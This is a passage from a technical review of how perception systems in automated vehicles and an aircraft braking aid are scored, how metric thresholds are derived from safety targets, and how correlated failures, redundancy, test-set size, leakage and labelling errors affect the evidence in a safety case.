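For a phantom, the second measure multiplies the average braking it would require by how long it lasts, which gives the speed the vehicle would lose for no reason. In one recorded scene, a phantom stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. It never required more than gentle braking, but the total speed loss came to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. A third measure gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object. In another scene, the detector missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. The braking score reached its maximum of 10 m/s², although a gentle lane change would have been enough to avoid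 the vehicle.

Kaul and colleagues applied the measures to three detection systems on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for critical effort, so most of the errors that lower precision and recall would have required little effort from the vehicle.

The number of dangerous errors is much less certain, because it depends on how the software selects objects that could collide with the vehicle. The main version keeps any object that the vehicle could meet within five seconds under moderate acceleration in any direction, and ignores lanes. On nuScenes it kept 12,446 missed objects and rated 2,946 of them critical or worse. Roughly 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the vehicle's path, often on the other side of the road. A stricter version, which projects one path for each vehicle, kept 303 missed objects and rated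 47 critical or worse, but it may overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause. The count of critical misses therefore differs by a factor of about 60 depending on a setting for which reviewers have no agreed standard. Kaul and colleagues say the scores are suitable for finding failures to examine, "not safety certification".

It is still useful to count phantoms and misses separately, because a single combined score would hide the trade-off between them. For cars on nuScenes, BEVFusion, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, produced 454 phantoms above the critical threshold, while AB3DMOT produced 4,816. However, BEVFusion had 919 critical misses, compared with 696 for AB3DMOT. Part of the difference may come from the confidence cut-off, which the team set to 0.1 for every system although their confidence scores are not comparable.

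### Scoring the consequences of a collision

Neither of these approaches accounts for who would be hurt. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a metric, first presented in 2020, that does. It identifies missed objects that would come too close to the vehicle, estimates the speed of impact, and multiplies the detection score by a factor that depends on the likely harm. The factor is 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, and 0.5 for a risk of serious ones. It is 0 if someone would probably die, so a single miss of that kind reduces the whole score to zero.

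*EPSM*, from the same research group, replaces these steps with continuous values.

1. Each object gets a criticality between 0 and 1. For objects on a collision course it depends on the time to collision, TTC, in seconds:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(TTC - 2.5)}}.$$

The value is 0.99 at one second before a collision, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and the highest value applies. A pedestrian within about five or six metres always gets 1, since people on foot can change direction abruptly.

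2. Each object gets a severity between 0 and 1, which comes from statistical models of injuries in real accidents. For pedestrians it depends on the car's speed and the person's age.
3. The product of the two is the object's weight. The object score is one minus a weighted average in which the worst object counts sixteen times and the second worst four times.
4. A similar score rates lane detection, and a formula that stays close to the worse of the two combines them.

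In the paper's example, a car approaches a junction while another car comes from the left on a collision course. The detector never finds the second car. Over 28 frames, the F1-score stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1-score stays high because it only counts errors. A detector that finds seven of eight cars, with no false detections, has an F1-score of 0.93 whichever car it misses. Even with perfect lane detection, the combined score would stay low, at about 0.16 before a final adjustment, whereas an ordinary average of 0.04 and 1 would be 0.52.

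The example shows that such a failure can occur but doesn't measure how often. The team chose a scene that illustrates the problem, and used statistical models of a detector instead of a real network so that they could control the errors. They say that accuracy and safety scores agree in most scenarios. Across 159 simulated accident scenarios, the mean F1-score was 0.97 and the mean object score was 0.70, with a low of 0.02. On the paper's scale, a score between 0.6 and 0.8 means "good, low risk of bodywork damage", so a developer who reported only the mean would again hide the worst cases.

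The weights are also judgements, and anyone who accepts the final score as evidence accepts them too. A reviewer could reasonably ask why the worst object counts sixteen times rather than ten or fifty, or why a probable death lowers the score gradually when the older version reduced it to zero.

### Whether the scores track collisions

A safety-oriented score may predict driving outcomes no better than mAP, even if it seems sensible. Researchers test this by putting different detectors into the same simulated vehicle and comparing their scores with the number of collisions. They usually summarize the results with the Pearson correlation, whose absolute value is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if the results lie exactly on a straight line.

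Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, did this with 16 detectors that use a laser scanner. The detectors came from eight designs, each with one version trained for 36 hours and another for 72. They used each detector to drive 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and kept the tracking, planning and control software the same.

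They also tried a different type of score, based on the planner. They ran the planning software once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measured how far apart the two planned paths were. This is attractive because errors that don't change the plan don't affect the score.

| Study | Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision | 0.90 |
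| | NDS | 0.91 |
| | Average precision, weighted towards nearby objects | 0.96 |
| | Planner-based, average gap between paths | 0.77 |
| | Planner-based, gap at the end of the paths | 0.65 |
| Liao and colleagues (2026) | mAP | 0.70 |
| | NDS | 0.81 |
| | mAUSC | 0.81 |
| | NDS-USC | 0.93 |

Average precision thus did well in the first study, and the planner-based scores did worse. One likely reason is that the size of a change in the plan is a poor measure of its danger. A two-metre shift in the path can be safe on an empty road, while a half-metre shift may be enough to hit a cyclist.

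The figures from Liao and colleagues come from their own earlier simulation study and are less favourable to mAP. In both studies, however, the best predictor of collisions was a score that gives special weight to what is close to the vehicle or to the side of an object facing the vehicle. This supports the criticism of standard scores, but not the stronger claim that they are useless.

Neither study settles how large the advantage is. With 16 detectors, a standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, and for 0.77 it runs from about 0.44 to 0.92. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the detectors come in pairs with the same design. Schreier and colleagues calculated detection scores from the same simulated drives in which they counted collisions, so scores from a separate dataset might predict collisions less well. They used one planner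 and one simulator, and warn that other planners may depend on different features of the detections. Their planner also received the lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator. In the other study, the team that proposed NDS-USC also ran the comparison.

How well a measurement performs also depends on the outcome it is meant to predict. In the first study, weighting towards nearby objects improved the prediction of collisions but worsened that of CARLA's Driving Score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for violations. Cautious vehicles have fewer collisions but complete less of the route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in eight complete driving systems. An overall score from recorded scenes had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulated driving score, but its collision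 component alone had a correlation of only 0.45. The system with the best collision component came fifth in the simulator, partly because the benchmark penalises slow driving. The systems' results on that component also ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, which makes a high correlation hard to obtain. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence against measuring collisions.

Scores on recorded data can be much less closely correlated with driving performance for complete driving systems than for detectors. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared 82 versions of a driving model that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. Two scores that earlier researchers had recommended, both based on steering errors, correlated with the Driving Score at only 0.22 and 0.56. A new score that gives more weight to moments when the model is uncertain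 reached 0.69. A developer therefore cannot assume that the 0.90 correlation for detectors holds for other tests on recorded data.

### What changes when the score changes

The choice of score can change which detector a developer selects. Liao and colleagues compared nine detectors on nuScenes: four that use cameras, four that use a laser scanner and one that uses both. The ranking by mAP and NDS changed under the safety-oriented scores, and some apparent advantages shrank. They then trained two of the camera detectors, PETR and PGD, further with the same method. Afterwards, PETR had an mAP of about 53%, against 47% for PGD, but PGD was slightly ahead on the safety-oriented NDS-USC, at 65.3% to 64.7%.

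The difference was larger when the team added roadside sensors to a vehicle's own. With laser scanners, the additional sensors raised mAP from 57% to 67%, measured from the vehicle's viewpoint. When the team replaced IoU with a version that gives more weight to the near side of each object, mAP rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far away.

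Liao and colleagues went beyond correlation with an experiment on SparseDrive, a model that learns detection and planning together. They penalized errors in box position more heavily on the near side of an object and left the rest of the training unchanged. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, while the standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%. This is good evidence that a detector can become safer while its accuracy score gets worse. The test used recorded drives, in which other road users could not react to the vehicle.

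### Why a correlation cannot say which detector is safe enough

A high correlation helps a developer to choose between detectors. For a safety case the developer must also show that the chosen one is good enough, and a correlation contains no information about that. For any constant k and any positive constant m,

$$\text{corr}(X,\; k + mY) = \text{corr}(X, Y).$$

The correlation between detection score and number of collisions would be the same if every detector had a hundred times as many collisions. The correlation of 0.90 in the CARLA study therefore does not show whether any of the 16 detectors is safe enough for a public road.

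Even the ranking is uncertain for detectors with similar scores. A correlation of 0.90 leaves 19% of the variance in collisions unexplained, so the typical prediction error is 44% of the standard deviation in collisions across detectors. The relationship may also weaken once developers train for the score, because they can improve it without reducing collisions. A developer whose detectors are all better than those in the study has no data on whether the relationship holds for them.

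Liao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty when they estimate how many collisions roadside sensors might prevent at a junction. They assume that the change in collisions is

$$\Delta Col = \rho \cdot \frac{\sigma_{Col}}{\sigma_{score}} \cdot \Delta score,$$

where ρ is the correlation and each σ is a standard deviation. With ρ = −0.8, a typical spread of 5 points in the score and an improvement of 7.5 points, they predict 2.81 fewer collisions a year, from a starting value of 5.48. The correlation supplies only one of the numbers. The scale comes from the two standard deviations, which they assume. If the spread of scores were 10 points instead of 5, the predicted benefit would be half as large. Their figure for the spread in collisions is also doubtful, since it describes random variation from year to year at one junction and not the differences between detectors. For a junction with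 1.44 collisions a year, the same formula predicts none at all. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on strong assumptions and call for more rigorous tests.

A developer can use mAP to follow progress during training, and the safety-oriented scores to find errors that deserve attention. A simpler measure is better for the claim in the safety case. For an emergency braking system, this could be the share of pedestrians in or near the car's path, within its stopping distance, that the detector misses at the confidence cut-off the car will use. A separate figure would cover false detections that make the car brake. Both cover less than a composite score, but a reviewer can see which events they count and ask how often each would lead to a crash.

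## Deriving a threshold from a safety target

A developer who reports the share of pedestrians missed within the stopping distance must also say how small that share has to be. The SMIRK team started from a figure in a worked example. A reviewer can trace the threshold if the developer starts from the risk that people will accept from the whole vehicle and works down to the network. This takes both arithmetic and choices, and the choice that can change the threshold most is whether to assume that the network's errors are independent of one another.

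### Choosing an acceptable level of risk

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for how much risk to accept. Under the one used in British safety practice, risks must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so a developer has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a second camera costs £100 per car and would prevent one death for every 100,000 cars, which is £10 million per death prevented. If the developer values preventing a death at £2 million, it can leave the camera out if "grossly" means three times, but has to add it if "grossly" means ten times. Testing the camera can't determine which multiplier is right.

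A rule from French railways requires a new system to be at least as good as the existing one. This avoids putting a price on a life, but somebody has to choose which existing system to compare against. Cars with automatic emergency braking are a stricter comparison than cars without it. The rule also assumes that the existing risk is acceptable.

For automated driving, a German government ethics commission proposed a "positive risk balance". It held that approval is justifiable only if automated systems promise to do less harm than human drivers. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, turn this into a formula. They describe how BMW argued for the safety of its first system that lets the driver look away, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For each level of injury, they require

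$$k_s \cdot \lambda_{system} < \lambda_{human},$$

where each λ is a number of injury events per hour and k_s is a safety factor greater than one. In their example, which uses invented figures, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. The system must then cause fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such events per hour, divided by k_s.

The formula leaves several choices open, and *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) shows how much they matter. In 2019, Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres overall but 1.1 on motorways. A developer who compared a motorway system with all driving, rather than with motorway driving, could therefore allow almost four times as many deaths. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that people will want a machine to fail 10 to 100 times less often than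 a human, and that perception may use between a tenth and a half of the total risk. They acknowledge that they have no deeper ethical or scientific justification for the first range. Together, the two ranges can change the limit for perception by a factor of 50. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave about 30 deaths a year in Germany, compared with about four from lightning.

An average can also hide an increase in risk for one group. The formula separates levels of injury but not groups of victims, so a system that saves many drivers and kills a few more pedestrians could have a positive balance. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent.

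Another criterion, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. Werling and colleagues put this rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year and allow the system to add at most a twentieth of it. For someone who uses the system 400 hours a year, the limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Someone who uses it twice as long would need a system with half that hourly rate, whereas the positive risk balance does not depend on hours of use. The choice of a twentieth is also a judgement. A safety case should record who made such choices and why, since every later number depends on them.

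### From injuries per hour to failures per encounter

A limit on injuries per hour covers all hazards together, so the developer has to divide it among them. Werling and colleagues then calculate how often the system may fail in each situation. For situations that arise suddenly, they use

$$\lambda_{injury} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i.$$

Here λ_s is how often the situation arises per hour, p_b is the probability that the system reacts wrongly, p_c is the probability that a wrong reaction leads to a collision, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the level in question.

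One of their examples is a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The car ahead steers around it, and the automated car must notice it in time. They assume that this happens once in 50 hours, that a wrong reaction always leads to a collision, and that one collision in ten is fatal. If the developer allots 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour to the situation, the permitted failure probability is

$$p_b = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

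The system is allowed one failure in two million encounters. The allotment of 10⁻⁹ is a tenth of the death rate for human drivers in the same example, but the developer could have chosen a different share. Werling and colleagues expect developers to reallocate such shares between situations during development, as long as the total stays within the limit.

They sometimes accept a risk or remove a function instead of adding a safety measure. They estimate that a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, and accept that risk even though the car would not react. When a required failure probability looks unattainable, as for automatic lane changes in another example, they advise removing the function. Narrowing the domain in this way can also make the target stricter, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions.

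### Twelve images of a No Entry sign

These calculations give a limit for the system's reaction to an encounter. To get a limit for the network, the developer must also know how errors in single images combine. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works this out for an aircraft braking aid. While the aircraft taxis, the system uses a camera to detect the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport, and warns the crew when it finds one. Pai leaves automatic braking out of the analysis. Pai takes the example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) and corrects parts of that paper's analysis.

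1. The safety assessment rates a missing warning as "minor", since the pilots are still the main safeguard and should see the sign themselves. American aviation guidance permits failures of this severity with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into a system failure, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this because an average flight passes two such signs. The target is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states it per taxi operation, although halving it makes it a limit for each sign.
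3. The system has 12 images in which to find the sign. This number follows from the aircraft's top taxiing speed, its braking, the pilots' reaction time and the distance at which the camera must see the sign.
4. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It misses the sign if the network fails in 7 or more.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If each image fails independently with this probability, the chance of missing the sign altogether is

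$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai adds a margin and requires the network to miss at most one image in ten, which is a recall of at least 0.9. If the formula is right, the system then misses about one sign in 20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵), a quarter of the target.

The limit also depends on the confirmation rule. The network could miss about 17% of images if the system needed only five detections, but only about 8% if it needed seven. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and a miss rate of 19%, using a different probability formula. Pai's formula gives 4 × 10⁻⁴ for those values, twice the target. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for false detections to trigger a warning. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements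 too optimistic.

One of Pai's other requirements, that the network miss at most 18.7% of the images in any set of 12, does not follow from the target. The figure comes from adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses. Three misses in 12 would violate this requirement, although the system tolerates six. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 would miss at least three on about 11% of approaches even if its errors were independent. A reviewer who saw both figures in a list of requirements might assume they were equally well founded.

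Thresholds derived in this way apply only to the system they came from. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses two numbers from Salay and colleagues' stopped-car example in a safety case for a different kind of detector: nine missed frames to lose the car and five more to cause a crash. The second number depends on the vehicle's speed, its brakes and the number of frames per second, so anyone who reuses it has to show that these match the original example.

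### Whether twelve images are twelve chances

At its top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilots' three-second reaction time and needs another 20 metres to brake. The camera must see the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. These images show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same angle, so glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next.

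The table shows what happens to Pai's result when the average miss rate stays at 0.1 but the misses coincide in different ways.

| How the misses occur | Chance of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Each image fails independently | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| Images fail in groups of three | 0.0037 | 19 times |
| The network misses 1% of signs in 90% of images, and other images fail independently | 0.01 | 50 times |
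| All 12 images fail together | 0.1 | 500 times |

A test that counted single images would give a recall of 0.9 in every row. In the second row, each failure lasts only about a third of a second, yet the system misses the target by a wide margin. The third row, perhaps the most realistic, describes a network that does slightly better than required on 99% of signs and almost always fails on the rest, which might be faded, dirty or partly hidden. Improving its performance on the ordinary signs would not be enough to meet the target, because failures on the difficult 1% alone exceed it 50 times over.

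Recorded driving data support the view that misses persist. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby times as "highly correlated". In one recording, a detector followed a car for some time, lost it for three steps and then found it again. They attribute the loss to the car's distance and its black surface, which absorbs laser light. A tracker that treated misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, would have lowered its estimate that the car existed from 99.9% to 11%. A model in which objects can become temporarily undetectable kept the estimate at 87.5%. This model notably improved tracking with all three detectors that Motro and Ghosh tested.

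The cause of an error affects how long it lasts. Salay and colleagues suggest that position errors caused by rain can count as independent from frame to frame, because the drops move. Errors caused by a car's reflective surface will recur in every frame, because the surface stays the same. They conclude that a safety case needs different formulas for different conditions, whereas Pai uses one formula for every sign.

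Pai acknowledges, as a threat to the method's validity, that consecutive images are correlated and that the condition for the formula is therefore not met. Pai argues that the requirements nevertheless meet the target by construction, because they were calculated from it, and that the formula serves only to set them. To show that the finished system meets all ten requirements, developers must test it with realistic, correlated images and may not use the formula as evidence. Pai also argues that random failure lies between perfect behaviour and the worst case, so that any network that meets the requirements will meet the target.

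The first part of the defence holds only under the model's assumptions. If a network fails on every image of one sign in ten and recognises the other nine in every image, its miss rate is exactly 0.1. It meets the requirement for single images, but the system still misses 10% of signs, so meeting that requirement does not guarantee meeting the target.

The second part is stronger. Pai's ten requirements include the original target, so a developer who checked all ten would discover that this network fails. But checking the target directly means counting missed signs over a very large number of approaches, which the threshold for single images seemed to make unnecessary. The threshold is still a useful goal during development, since a network with a much higher miss rate is unlikely to meet the target, but it can't replace the test of whole approaches in the safety case.

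### Adding sensors

Werling and colleagues loosen the threshold for each network in another way, by using several sensors. In their blocked-lane example, a camera, a radar and a laser scanner each have their own detection software, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect the obstacle. One missed detection cannot then prevent braking, and one false detection cannot cause it. If the three channels fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that at least two fail is

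$$p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1p_3(1-p_2) + p_2p_3(1-p_1) + p_1p_2p_3.$$

The first three terms cover the cases in which exactly two channels fail, and the last covers the failure of all three.

With a failure probability of 10⁻² for each channel, this gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, these shared failures add 10⁻³. The rest contribute about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the total is roughly four times the figure for independent channels.

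The same calculation can run backwards, from the target to the threshold for each channel.

| Permitted failure probability of the system | Threshold for a single channel | Three independent channels | Three channels that share a tenth of their failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (Pai's sign) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ (the blocked lane) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

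If a tenth of the failures are shared, the threshold becomes four times stricter for the first target and about 80 times stricter for the second, so shared failures have a larger effect when the developer needs more redundancy.

Independence also determines how much testing the design saves. Werling and colleagues imagine 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians in which the three sensors fail zero, one and two times. They estimate each failure probability as

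$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{failures} + 1}{\text{trials} + 2},$$

which avoids concluding that a sensor with no observed failures never fails. The voting formula then gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole vehicle, they would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure. They conclude that the design reduces the required data by a factor of 100.

This factor comes from the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues make explicitly "in this first analysis". The same 1,000 encounters provide much weaker evidence about failures that coincide. If no two sensors failed in the same encounter, the same rule gives an estimated joint failure probability of 1 in 1,002, about 90 times the figure from the voting formula. The data do not support the lower figure without a separate reason to believe that the failures are independent.

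Gottschalk and colleagues show that this is a general difficulty. For two channels with the same small failure probability p_sub, the probability that both fail is approximately

$$p_{system} \approx \rho\, p_{sub} + p_{sub}^2,$$

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 for independent channels and 1 for channels that always fail together. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the saving in test data to a factor of about 100. Showing that the correlation is low enough to save more takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

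They also measured the correlation in simple image classifiers. Two networks trained on the same images of handwritten letters had a correlation of 0.71 between their errors. Changing the design of one network or the way its training began made almost no difference. Training the two on separate images lowered the correlation to 0.58. Each was then wrong on about 10% of letters. With this correlation, both are wrong on about 6.5% of letters, compared with about 1% if they failed independently. Training networks specifically to make different errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

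These were small networks classifying letters and everyday objects, so the figures do not carry over to a car with three kinds of sensor. A further experiment gave networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a rough stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough for the saving that independence would allow. A camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit, so their failures may well be less correlated, but a safety case needs a value for that correlation.

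In BMW's method, Werling and colleagues address shared causes of failure by requiring separate training data for each channel and estimating performance within each driving situation, since the situation can affect several sensors. For instance, radar and laser scanners can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long stopping distances. When the team can identify such a cause, they split the data by it or add it to a statistical model of the whole situation. For causes that nobody has identified, they acknowledge that rare failures provide little information about how often channels fail together.

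The blocked-lane example shows why this modelling is necessary. In simulation, 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters ended in a severe or fatal injury. At one encounter every 50 hours, the injury rate was more than seven times the limit for all situations together. Cases in which two sensors never detected the obstacle could explain at most a fifth of these injuries. Most of the risk came from late detection at higher speeds, where all three channels detected the obstacle later and the car needed more room to stop. A threshold for missed obstacles alone would not have revealed this problem. The team solved it by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

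### What the target determines by itself

It is possible to derive a threshold for the network without assuming anything about how its errors coincide. With a miss rate of p, the network misses 12p of the 12 images on average. Every missed sign accounts for at least seven of those misses, so

$$P(\text{sign missed}) \le \frac{12p}{7}.$$

This is a case of Markov's inequality, which guarantees Pai's target if p is at most about 0.00012 (a recall of 99.988%). No looser threshold can guarantee it, because the misses might come in groups of exactly seven. Pai's limit of 0.124 is about a thousand times higher, and the entire difference comes from assuming that images fail independently. Similarly, if three sensor channels vote and nothing is known about how they fail together, each may fail at most two-thirds as often as the target allows for the whole system, so redundancy makes the threshold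 stricter.

Willers and colleagues wrote that developers often cannot derive the threshold analytically. For the braking aid, the arithmetic is simple once the developer has fixed the inputs. The number of images follows from speeds and distances that an engineer can measure, and the confirmation rule is part of the design. The severity rating, the permitted probability and the share given to missed signs are decisions about acceptable risk. The number of signs per flight and the way misses coincide are empirical, and the developer has to make assumptions about them until there are data.

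A developer who cannot reach 99.988% can replace the assumption of independence with two claims that a test could refute. The first is that the network misses at most 10% of images of ordinary signs, and that these misses are close to independent. The formula then uses up 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the target, which leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for signs that the network persistently fails to recognise. The second claim is therefore that at most one sign in about 6,700 is of this kind. Thousands of images of the same few signs would not support this claim, because it concerns the variety of signs that aircraft will meet.

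## Judging how much a test set shows

The miss rate that matters to a safety case is the one over all the signs or pedestrians that the system will ever meet, and nobody can observe it. Testers estimate it from a sample. If the network misses k of n examples, they take k/n as an estimate of the true rate p, and the typical error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a network that misses a tenth of its images, this is 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 test images and 0.09 with 100,000. The formula holds only under certain conditions:

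- The examples are independent of one another.
- They are representative, meaning that situations occur in the test about as often, and in the same variety, as in real use.
- The labels are correct.
- Nobody has used the test set to tune the network or to choose between versions of it.

A calculated margin of error accounts only for chance variation in the sample. In their argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish the uncertainty measured by a statistical technique from doubt about whether the technique's assumptions hold. A larger test set reduces only the statistical uncertainty.

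### A test without a single miss

Suppose a system misses each sign independently with probability p. It gets through n signs without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses n so that a system at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small.

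The aircraft braking aid is allowed to miss a No Entry sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, the share of the risk that its safety assessment allots to missed signs. Showing directly that it meets this limit takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. The tester counts each approach once, as a success or a failure, so how the errors in its 12 images coincide does not matter.

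A miss during the test does not rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer.

| Signs missed | Encounters needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
| 5 | 52,600 |

The tester has to choose a row in advance, because starting with the first row and moving down after every miss gives an inadequate system several chances to pass.

Good systems can also often fail the shortest test, which permits no misses. A braking aid that misses only one sign in 20,000, the rate Pai's formula predicts, would fail it 53% of the time. The same aid would fail 21% of the time under a plan that permits two misses in 31,500 encounters.

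### Counting signs or counting images

Pai also calculates how many images a developer needs to check the miss rate for single images. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Here ε is the largest error the developer will tolerate and δ is the probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the rate of 0.124 at which the braking aid would no longer meet its target. With δ = 0.001, the developer needs 26,393 independent images. Pai calls this figure pessimistic because the inequality holds however the data are distributed. The usual normal approximation gives about 6,800.

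| | Test of whole encounters | Test of single images |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 15,000 encounters | 26,393 images |
| Passing result | No sign missed | At most 10% of images missed |
| Confidence | 95% | 99.9% |
| Assumption about the sample | Independent, representative encounters | Independent, representative images |
| Further assumption needed to reach the target | None | Misses within an approach are independent |

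The 12 images from one approach are not independent, so they can't be counted as 12 separate tests. Keeping only one image from each approach would make the images independent, but the test would then need 26,393 approaches, which is more than the direct test needs, and the result would show less. Part of the difference arises because the image test uses 99.9% confidence and the direct test uses 95%. At 95%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 12,800 images, and at 99.9% the direct test requires about 34,500 encounters. At equal confidence, the image test therefore needs somewhat less testing, but only by relying on the last assumption in the table.

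Statisticians have a standard discount for data that come in groups. If each group has m members whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n examples are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same approach, 26,393 images in groups of 12 are worth about 4,100.

Repeated encounters with the same sign should be discounted in the same way. Suppose an aircraft makes the 15,000 approaches by passing 500 signs 30 times each, and that if the network misses a sign once, it misses it every time. The test then counts as only 500 independent encounters. With no misses, it would support a miss rate below 0.6%, a limit 30 times the target. The test plan should therefore state how many different signs the aircraft will pass, at how many airports and in what weather.

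### Leaked images and wrong labels

A network can score well on a test set because the test images closely resemble its training images. Abrecht and colleagues describe how this happens when developers split nearly identical frames from one recording between the training and test sets, or record both sets in the same part of a city. Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, guards against this by assigning each city to only one of its subsets.

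Information also leaks when a team keeps scoring new versions on the same test images, even if nobody trains on them. If 20 versions each have a true miss rate of 10%, and their errors on 1,000 test images are unrelated, the best of them will appear to miss about 8%. Abrecht and colleagues cite research on machine learning competitions which found that such reuse can make the chosen model's score unreliable, though it does not necessarily lead people to choose the wrong model.

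Fresh test data do not remove the problem of repeated attempts. If 14 successive versions of the braking aid each have a true miss rate of exactly one sign in 5,000, and each is tested on 15,000 new encounters, the chance that at least one version has no misses in its test is 51%. A reviewer therefore needs to know about the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

Wrong labels can distort a score in either direction. If an annotator marks an object by mistake, the network is charged with a miss for correctly ignoring it. If an annotator overlooks a real object, a miss on that object isn't counted. At the precision the braking aid needs, even a few labeling errors matter. If annotators overlook one sign in 5,000 because it is faded, and the network overlooks the same signs, the report will show no misses even though the network has missed as many signs as it is allowed to.

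Correcting the labels in a test set can make the network's score more misleading. Testers normally investigate every recorded miss and remove those caused by bad labels. Nothing prompts them to look for traffic signs that both the annotator and the network missed, so their corrections tend to raise the score. A second team that labels a random sample of the images from scratch would find some of these missing signs.

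### What one recall figure conceals

Even with independent images and perfect labels, a detector's average performance over all conditions may not match its performance in any one of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained YOLOv12-Large, a later detector from the same family as SMIRK's, on BDD100K, a public dataset of 100,000 varied road images. On the dataset's 10,000 validation images, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 0.653, but in fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22.

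CUBICS is their method for keeping such differences visible.

1. The developer divides the operational design domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as weather and time of day.
2. For each situation, the developer counts hits and misses. With h hits among n people, the estimated recall is (h + 1)/(n + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(n + 2). The estimate starts at one half, and the data gradually outweigh that starting point.
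3. If it is unclear which situation an observation belongs to, the method divides it. A miss that occurred in rain with a probability of 80% adds 0.8 of a miss to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry one.
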